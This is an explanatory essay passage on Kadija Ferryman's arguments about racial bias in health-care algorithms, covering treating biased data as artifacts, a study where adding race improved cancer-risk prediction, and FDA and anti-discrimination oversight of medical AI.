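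Ferryman also calls for attention to racialization, which she defines as the creation, circulation and maintenance of racial hierarchies, so it involves ranking people as well as sorting them. She contrasts it with two more common explanations of inequality in health technology. People who talk about a "digital divide" want to widen access to the internet and online medical records, and people who talk about "data bias" want to fix the dataset. Ferryman accepts both aims but compares removing biased tools one at a time to a game of Whac-A-Mole, because the institutions that produced the first faulty tool keep producing others. She also wants developers to ask what histories their data reflect and whose expertise shaped the tool.

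### The 2023 article

Ferryman developed the idea for doctors with Ghassemi, of MIT, and Maxine Mackintosh, of Genomics England and the Alan Turing Institute, in *Considering Biased Data as Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Health Care* (2023), published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The paper starts from the programmers' saying "garbage in, garbage out". Developers who think of flawed data as garbage will replace or repair it. Ferryman, Mackintosh and Ghassemi want developers to keep skewed or incomplete records as evidence of medical practices and the beliefs behind them, as an archaeologist keeps a broken pot as evidence of how people lived. According to Ouyang (2023), in *How an archaeological approach can help leverage biased data in AI*, Ghassemi also compared such data to a cracked mirror, which gives a partial and perhaps unflattering reflection.

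The article then compares this approach with the usual technical one. Ferryman presented the comparison in a keynote to imaging specialists, which AuntMinnie covered in *SIIM*.

| Problem | Technical response | Artifact response |
|---|---|---|
| Race-corrected data | Adjust the model for differences in performance between groups; collect more data on those groups | Ask why someone introduced the correction, whether it has changed and how doctors use it; then revise the model's assumptions or the problem it is meant to solve |
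| Missing data | Fill gaps with estimates; drop groups likely to have gaps; look for other sources | Ask why the data are missing; study undertreatment and exclusion; teach people about barriers to care; build new tools if necessary |

The article illustrates race-corrected data with the kidney equation. A team that didn't know about the multiplier might notice that its model performed differently for Black patients and adjust the output until the gap closed, which would add a second correction to the first. A team that knew the history could make a better technical fix by going back to the creatinine values and recalculating every eGFR with the 2021 equation. It could also recalculate old lung function results that came from race-specific equations, if the laboratory kept the raw volumes.

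Missing data are harder to handle. Teams usually fill a gap by estimating the absent value from similar patients. This works poorly if the patients who got the test differ from those who didn't in ways the record doesn't show, as they might under Watson's screening rule. A team that finds out why the tests are missing can judge whether its estimates are believable, and may also learn that the clinic needs a different referral policy more than a model.

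Ferryman presents the artifact approach as a complement to technical work. She told the imaging specialists that she was not against filling in missing data or building better datasets, but that "we shouldn't throw out the data that we have as garbage". The article is an opinion piece and does not test whether teams that work this way build better models. Its kidney example is persuasive partly because the history was already well known. A team with an unfamiliar dataset would have to do the historical research first, and might not find a clear answer.

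Ferryman had earlier suggested, in Discover's *How Bias Can Creep into Health Care Algorithms and Data* (2022), that a model's failures could be informative. She pointed to research that used AI to assess existing data and proposed treating the AI as a starting point. If an algorithm is less accurate for women or for people with public insurance, that may be a sign that their care is inequitable. Lower accuracy does not prove this, however, because accuracy can also fall when a group is small in the data or its illnesses are harder to predict.

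In a letter about the article that the journal published that November, *Informative Artifacts in AI-Assisted Care*, Azizi, Vedelli and Anand (2023) warned that AI trained on data lacking race and ethnicity is inherently biased and likely to widen health inequities. Their concern matters most for tools already in use, since understanding a dataset's history doesn't help a patient for whom the model has just produced a wrong result. It is a weaker objection to the article's recommendations, which include revising models and building new ones.

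### When adding race improves the prediction

*Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities in data quality* (Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson, 2024) presents the hardest case for anyone suspicious of race in algorithms. It examines what happens when an input is less reliable for one racial group than for another. The input is family history of colorectal cancer, which doctors use to decide who needs earlier or more frequent screening. A patient's record may show no family history because no relative had the disease, because the doctor never asked, or because the patient didn't know.

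Their data came from a study of 77,836 adults aged 40 to 74 in twelve southeastern states, 69.1 percent of them Black. Participants reported their own family histories, and the researchers tracked colorectal cancer over the next ten years. Black participants were slightly more likely than white participants to develop the cancer (1.5 percent against 1.3), but less likely to report a family history of it (5.9 percent against 8.4) and more likely to say they didn't know (7.2 percent against 4.4). A reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74 percent among white participants, after allowing for age, but made no detectable difference among Black participants.

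The team then built two models with the same inputs as a risk calculator from the National Institutes of Health. One left out race, while the other included it both as a factor that changed the baseline odds and as an interaction that let family history count differently for Black and white participants. Multiplying the published odds ratios gives the odds for each type of participant, relative to those of a white participant with no known family history and otherwise identical answers.

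| Participant | Model without race | Model with race |
|---|---|---|
| White, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| White, family history | 1.26 | 1.80 |
| Black, no known family history | 1.00 | 1.38 |
| Black, family history | 1.26 | 1.40 |

The model without race averaged the two groups, so it gave family history too little weight for white participants and too much for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk and overestimated white participants' risk. Adding race brought the predictions closer to the actual rates in both groups. Black participants then made up 74.4 percent of those in the top half of predicted risk, up from 66.1 percent, so more Black patients would be offered screening if doctors used the scores to decide. The model's ability to rank people by risk barely changed. Its AUC, the same measure as the C statistic in the lung studies, rose from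 0.608 to 0.611 for Black participants and from 0.612 to 0.613 for white participants.

The benefit for Black participants seems to come mostly from the higher baseline, which isn't mainly a correction for inaccurate family histories. Zink and colleagues attribute the higher baseline to several likely causes, including unequal screening, access to care and environment. The interaction is the part that deals with data quality, and underreporting alone probably can't explain its size. Suppose 8.4 percent of Black participants really had a family history, the same share that white participants reported. Then about 2.7 percent of the Black participants without a reported history would actually have one. Including them in the group without a history would reduce an odds ratio of 1.74 only to about 1.71, which is still far from 1.

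Something else must be weakening the link, perhaps participants naming the wrong type of cancer. The researchers considered other kinds of misreporting, and their result held when they coded family history differently and when they added education, income and insurance. But they had only the participants' own accounts of their relatives' illnesses, so they could not check which answers were wrong.

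Including race still improved prediction, which is a strong reason not to require developers to always delete it. Ferryman has not proposed that requirement. In her 2022 review, she wrote that leaving race out of risk algorithms "introduces other problems", and used the ventilator score to show why. The study illustrates her argument more than it refutes it, because race improved the model by acting as a proxy for unidentified causes. Including race also disadvantages some Black patients. If a Black woman knows for certain that her mother had colon cancer, the model adds almost no risk for it (1.40 instead of 1.38), because other people's answers were unreliable. More accurate family histories would help her in a way that the race term can't.

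But the study exposes a practical weakness in the artifact approach. Finding out why the histories are unreliable could take years, and a clinic that used the model without race in the meantime would flag fewer Black patients for screening. Zink and colleagues favor letting a model adjust for the flaws in today's data while medicine works to improve it.

### Deleting race or keeping it

The two sides of this debate partly agree. In *The subtleties of abolishing "race correction" in clinical artificial intelligence*, Abdalla, James and colleagues (2026) want to end race correction in AI, but they reject simply deleting race because biased historical data would still influence the model. Their scenarios include models that receive race directly, models that receive race-corrected inputs such as an old eGFR, and models that infer race from proxies. Deleting the race column addresses only the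 first.

Researchers at the RAND Corporation take the opposite position. According to Kennedy, in *Researchers Propose Framework to Ensure Equitable Healthcare Algorithms*, they argue that developers need race and ethnicity data in algorithms to combat bias effectively, and that a "race-blind" approach makes this harder. Part of their case is hard to dispute, because without recorded race, Obermeyer's team could not have found the fault in the spending algorithm, and Zink's could not have seen that family history predicted cancer in one group and not the other. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) likewise identifies the study of health disparities as a primary reason researchers still use the categories. But a hospital can keep race data to check a model's results without giving race to the model, so the need for checking doesn't by itself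 justify race as an input.

Including personal attributes such as self-reported race can also produce worse risk scores for minority patients, according to a 2023 study by Vinith Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Berk Ustun that Ouyang describes. Ghassemi says there is "no single right solution" and that the choice of whether to include race has to fit the evidence for each score. In practice, developers would need to build the model with and without race and compare the results for each group, since a better overall average can hide worse predictions for one group.

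## Ferryman's proposals for building and regulating health AI

Ferryman wants developers to think about equity while they are choosing a problem, a dataset and a label, which they do before they can compare models with and without race. She also wants regulators and hospitals to keep checking the tool once it is in use.

### Designing the tool

In her 2024 keynote to imaging specialists, Ferryman promoted "health equity by design", an approach the federal health IT office had called for that April. Designers who follow it set equity goals before building anything, so they don't depend on someone finding bias afterward. According to AuntMinnie, she still considered later audits important.

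Ferryman would start by having social scientists and historians work with the programmers and doctors. Together they would study where the data came from and, if necessary, change the problem they were trying to solve. The spending algorithm needed that kind of change, and a historian who could only comment on the finished design would have been little help.

*Ethical Machine Learning in Health Care* (Chen, Pierson and colleagues, 2020), a review Ferryman co-wrote, describes five stages, spanning a whole project, at which inequity can enter a model.

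| Stage | Example |
|---|---|
| Choosing the problem | The National Institutes of Health spends 3.4 times as much per patient on cystic fibrosis, more common in white people, as on sickle cell disease, which is similarly severe and more common in Black people |
| Collecting data | A model that predicted kidney injury did worse for women, who made up 6.38 percent of its training data |
| Defining the outcome | Women can have different heart attack symptoms and get delayed care, so labels taken from doctors' notes may miss their disease |
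| Developing the algorithm | A model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as less likely to die than those without it |
| Using the model | Chest X-ray models that worked well at one hospital did much worse at another |

In the pneumonia example, patients with asthma survived more often because the hospital treated them more aggressively, but the model learned only that they survived. A hospital that used the model to decide who could safely go home might have withdrawn the treatment that was keeping these patients alive. Adding more records from the same hospital would not have corrected the error, but a doctor who knew the treatment protocol could have explained it.

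Chen and colleagues advise developers to write down a model's goals and planned analysis in advance, to check for harm in each group, and to ask whether they should build a model at all. They mention that California reduced disparities in severe bleeding after childbirth without AI, by having staff weigh blood-soaked sponges so that everyone judged blood loss the same way. The review leaves open "when, if ever" developers should use race as an input.

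This kind of work takes time and money. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026) argue in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* that investors in health AI startups care far more about regulatory clearance than about evidence that patients benefit. A company that spends six months studying the history of its data may reach the market after its competitors.

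Ferryman heard similar doubts when she and Odia Kane, a doctoral student at Johns Hopkins, interviewed 22 professionals who work on health disparities. In *Perspectives on healthcare artificial intelligence policy from health equity professionals* (Ferryman and Kane, 2026), one interviewee said that companies may resist proving their tools are fair because they would have to reveal how the tools work. Others suggested using fairness as a selling point, which would help only if hospitals were willing to pay for it.

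### Using language models to reduce inequity

Ferryman also sees opportunities in AI. In *Using large language models to promote health equity* (Pierson, Shanmugam and colleagues, 2023), she and fourteen co-authors argue that researchers have concentrated too heavily on the harms of large language models, the systems behind chatbots. They checked a random sample of 100 language model papers that mentioned words such as "fairness" or "bias". Of the 33 that were actually about equity, 28 dealt with harms and 5 with ways to improve equity.

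They propose three uses. The first applies Ferryman's idea of data as artifact by treating medical notes as evidence about the doctors who wrote them. Doctors describe Black patients as "difficult" more often than white patients, and researchers have usually looked for such language by searching for particular words. A language model can use context, so it could also find subtler signs that a doctor doubted what a patient said.

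The second use is to extract facts about housing, employment and insurance from written notes, which researchers now do by hand. The third is to answer patients' medical questions in plain terms and in their own language when they can't easily see a doctor.

The paper proposes these uses without testing them, and each could go wrong in ways Ferryman has described elsewhere. If doctors ask only some patients about housing, a model that extracts housing problems from notes will miss them in the patients who weren't asked. Pierson and colleagues acknowledge that the models have their own biases. They also doubt that markets will reward tools for underserved patients, so they want governments to pay for these tools through research grants and purchasing. Funders could require developers to test a medical chatbot on real questions from these patients, in several languages.

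### Recording the faults in a dataset

Chen and colleagues recommend two kinds of document for users of a dataset or model. A datasheet describes how the data were collected. A model card summarizes, on about a page, how well a model performs and where its limits lie. One of Ferryman and Kane's interviewees wanted a warning label on datasets that lack diversity, and gave the example of a large collection of skin images that the interviewee said was 99 percent white.

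The Data Artifacts Glossary comes closer to Ferryman's own idea. Gameiro, Woite and colleagues (2025) describe it as an open-source catalog of potential biases in health datasets. Anyone can contribute through the software-sharing site GitHub, and community members review the entries. A team of experts worked out the categories of bias through rounds of discussion and reading, then tried the glossary on MIMIC-IV, a widely used collection of hospital records.

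MIMIC is a sensible place to start. Chen and colleagues point out that an earlier version, MIMIC-III, covers intensive care patients at a single Boston hospital whose patients are largely white. A developer in another city may not know that, and a shared glossary saves each new team from rediscovering it. It also partly answers the cost objection, since one group's historical research can serve many others. The only evidence so far is from the pilot, which tested the glossary's structure and its usefulness for identifying biases in one dataset. The pilot did not test whether developers who consult the glossary build better models or whether patients get better care.

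### What the FDA requires

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software that diagnoses or treats disease as a medical device. In *Addressing health disparities in the Food and Drug Administration's artificial intelligence*, Ferryman (2020) responded to the FDA's proposed framework for machine learning devices, arguing that the agency should consider health disparities both before and after a device goes on sale. Ferryman and Kane note that the FDA's early guidance on medical AI did not mention bias or disparities.

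Chen and colleagues also asked for health equity audits of devices in use. Review before sale can catch a device that already works badly for one group, but not problems that develop later, when a hospital changes its records system or a device reaches patients unlike those in the tests.

The FDA has since adopted some of this thinking. In a 2021 action plan, it promised to help improve methods for detecting algorithmic bias. The same year, it joined Canadian and British regulators in publishing principles that call for representative data, attention to performance in subgroups, and monitoring for unintended bias, though principles and guidance are weaker than requirements.

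The basic legal standard is a reasonable assurance that the device is safe and effective. Most AI devices meet it through the 510(k) route, in which the manufacturer shows that a device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market, often without a clinical trial. According to *FDA Oversight* (Sandalow, Adams and Loud, 2025), reviewers also consider whether the device performs consistently across groups of patients. In draft guidance from January 2025, the FDA asks manufacturers to describe known risks and potential sources of bias on the label. The text, which the consultancy Innolitics reproduces, lists what the FDA wants in a submission as "recommendations". A reviewer may therefore question a company about its results for Black patients, but the guidance does not oblige the company to publish them.

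The FDA doesn't review some important health AI tools. A 2016 law excludes certain software that supports doctors' decisions from FDA review if doctors can independently review the basis for its recommendations. The FDA also doesn't usually regulate scheduling or billing software. It did not regulate the Epic Sepsis Model, which more than half of US hospitals used, so an FDA rule on race and bias would not have covered that model. In an outside evaluation, the model missed 67 percent of patients with sepsis and set off alerts for 18 percent of all hospitalized patients.

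### What manufacturers disclose

Ferryman's team examined the public documents for AI devices the FDA had authorized. Ferryman's presentation slides, *Mitigating Racial and Ethnic Bias in Clinical Algorithms*, report that testing varied by device and that performance testing for most devices included no demographic information. The slides give no counts, but later studies do.

| Study | Devices | Any demographic information | Race or ethnicity |
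|---|---|---|---|
| Muralidharan and colleagues | 692, authorized 1995–2023 | 153 (22.1%) | 25 (3.6%) |
| *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* | 168, authorized in 2024 | 77 (45.8%), counting sex and race or ethnicity only | 26 (15.5%) |

The first row comes from *Health Disparities and Reporting Gaps in Artificial Intelligence (AI) Enabled Medical Devices* (Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues, 2024), and the second from *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (2025). The share of devices with information on race or ethnicity more than quadrupled, which is progress from a very low base. The middle column is less reliable because researchers define demographic information differently. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices*, a 2025 study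 of almost the same devices as the first row, counted only 31 of 691 (4.5 percent) with information on demographic characteristics.

That study also looked for test results broken down by patient group, which are more useful than a list of who took part. A company can state that 15 percent of its test patients were Black without revealing whether its device missed tumors more often in Black patients than in others. Only 60 of the 691 devices (8.7 percent) had separate results for any patient group, and only 17 had them by race or ethnicity.

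These figures describe public summaries, which contain only part of what a company submits. Lui and Wang (2026), in *The fairness paradox in public regulatory summaries*, caution that a summary's omission of the issue doesn't prove that the FDA ignored it. Confidentiality rules keep some of the evidence private, but this also means that hospitals can't use that evidence when deciding whether to buy a device.

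Publishing results by race would not always show how well a device works for each group, because the groups are often tiny. Where the summaries gave a study's size, the median was 300 patients. If 12 percent of the patients in a study of that size were Black and a fifth of all its patients had the disease, it would include about seven Black patients with the disease. If the device found six of them, its detection rate would be 86 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval would run from 42 to nearly 100 percent, too wide to show whether the device detects almost all cases in Black patients or fewer than half.

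To estimate a detection rate of about 85 percent to within five points, a company would need roughly 200 Black patients with the disease, or 1,000 Black patients in all. It could recruit extra Black patients without enlarging every other group, though that still costs money. It could also keep collecting results after the device goes on sale, when the number of patients grows without further recruitment. This is a good practical argument for the postmarket half of Ferryman's 2020 proposal.

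Manufacturers currently do most of that monitoring themselves. *The illusion of safety*, a report addressed to the FDA, criticizes how little outsiders can see of the process. The agency would also need staff to read the results, but by September 2025 it had nearly 15 percent fewer employees than in 2023.

### Rules outside the FDA

Ferryman divides the governance of clinical algorithms into layers. The layer within an institution includes committees and institutional review boards, which approve research on human subjects. Above it are privacy law, anti-discrimination law and the FDA. Another layer consists of nongovernmental bodies such as the World Health Organization and the Coalition for Health AI. Each layer leaves gaps. For example, a review board may never see a finished product that a hospital buys for routine care, because using it isn't research.

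In principle, anti-discrimination law covers more tools than FDA review does. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars discrimination in health care, and a 2024 federal rule applied it explicitly to clinical algorithms. The rule requires providers to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race and similar traits and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them, but it doesn't ban race as an input. Unlike FDA review, this duty falls on the hospital or clinic that uses the tool, so it can cover a simple equation as well as a machine learning product.

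Ferryman and Kane support the aim but worry about who will bear the cost. A poor hospital may struggle to maintain its computers, let alone hire people to check its algorithms as a wealthy one can, so a rule against discrimination could add to the burdens of the hospitals that serve the most disadvantaged patients. One interviewee warned that companies could pass on the cost of meeting equity rules and make the fairest tools too expensive for poorer hospitals.

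In May 2026, Ferryman and Kane warned that the Trump administration might not enforce the rule, given staff changes at the health department and the administration's view that diversity, equity and inclusion efforts are unlawful. Without enforcement, the rule's effect would depend largely on whether hospitals chose to comply.

That makes private bodies more important. The Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI have written guidance on the responsible use of AI. Interviewees wanted the Commission to use its influence as an accreditor to make hospitals consider equity. Guidance alone has limited force, but few hospitals would risk losing their accreditation.

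Ferryman and Kane propose a national coalition on health equity standards for AI. Developers, health systems, clinicians, patients and caregivers would agree on what evidence a tool needs, and the coalition could certify tools that meet the standard. It would also share advice among hospitals and lobby for investment in poorer ones. Commercial users would pay license fees for its resources, which is a weakness because the coalition would depend on fees from companies whose products it might certify. New York City's coalition against race-based algorithms relied on voluntary pledges and had difficulty holding members to them, and this one would probably have the same problem.

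The interviews are better evidence of what problems people expect than of which policies would work. Ten of the 22 interviewees worked in academic settings, and Ferryman recruited partly through her professional network. Some interviewees doubted the whole effort, including one who did not believe AI could do much about health inequities because so much happens to patients before they reach a clinic.

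### Do documents and audits help patients?

Most of these proposals produce information, such as datasheets, model cards, audit reports or certificates, which helps patients only if someone acts on it. A busy doctor may never open a model card, and a hospital that learns of a problem may have no alternative tool to buy. Lui and Wang make a similar criticism of longer FDA summaries. They want public documents to state who is responsible for fixing a suspected inequity and how patients or clinicians can challenge it.

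In her slides, Ferryman calls for research on how datasheets, model cards, algorithmic assessment tools and audit reports relate to health equity and outcomes. Few researchers have tested even the AI devices themselves for their effects on equity and outcomes. Of the 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025, Abulibdeh and colleagues could link only 34 to registered trials, and only 3 to trials that measured outcomes such as death, serious illness or readmission. Only three of the 34 trials reported results by race or ethnicity. The true numbers may be somewhat higher, because the search relied on trial links in the FDA's summary pages.

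Studying the documents' effects would cost less than running a trial of every device. Researchers could introduce model cards or regular audits at some hospitals before others, then compare how often doctors override bad predictions, how many patients get the right treatment, and whether gaps between racial groups narrow. The study of restored waiting time for kidney patients used a similar before-and-after comparison, and it measured transplants rather than how many hospitals had filed the paperwork.
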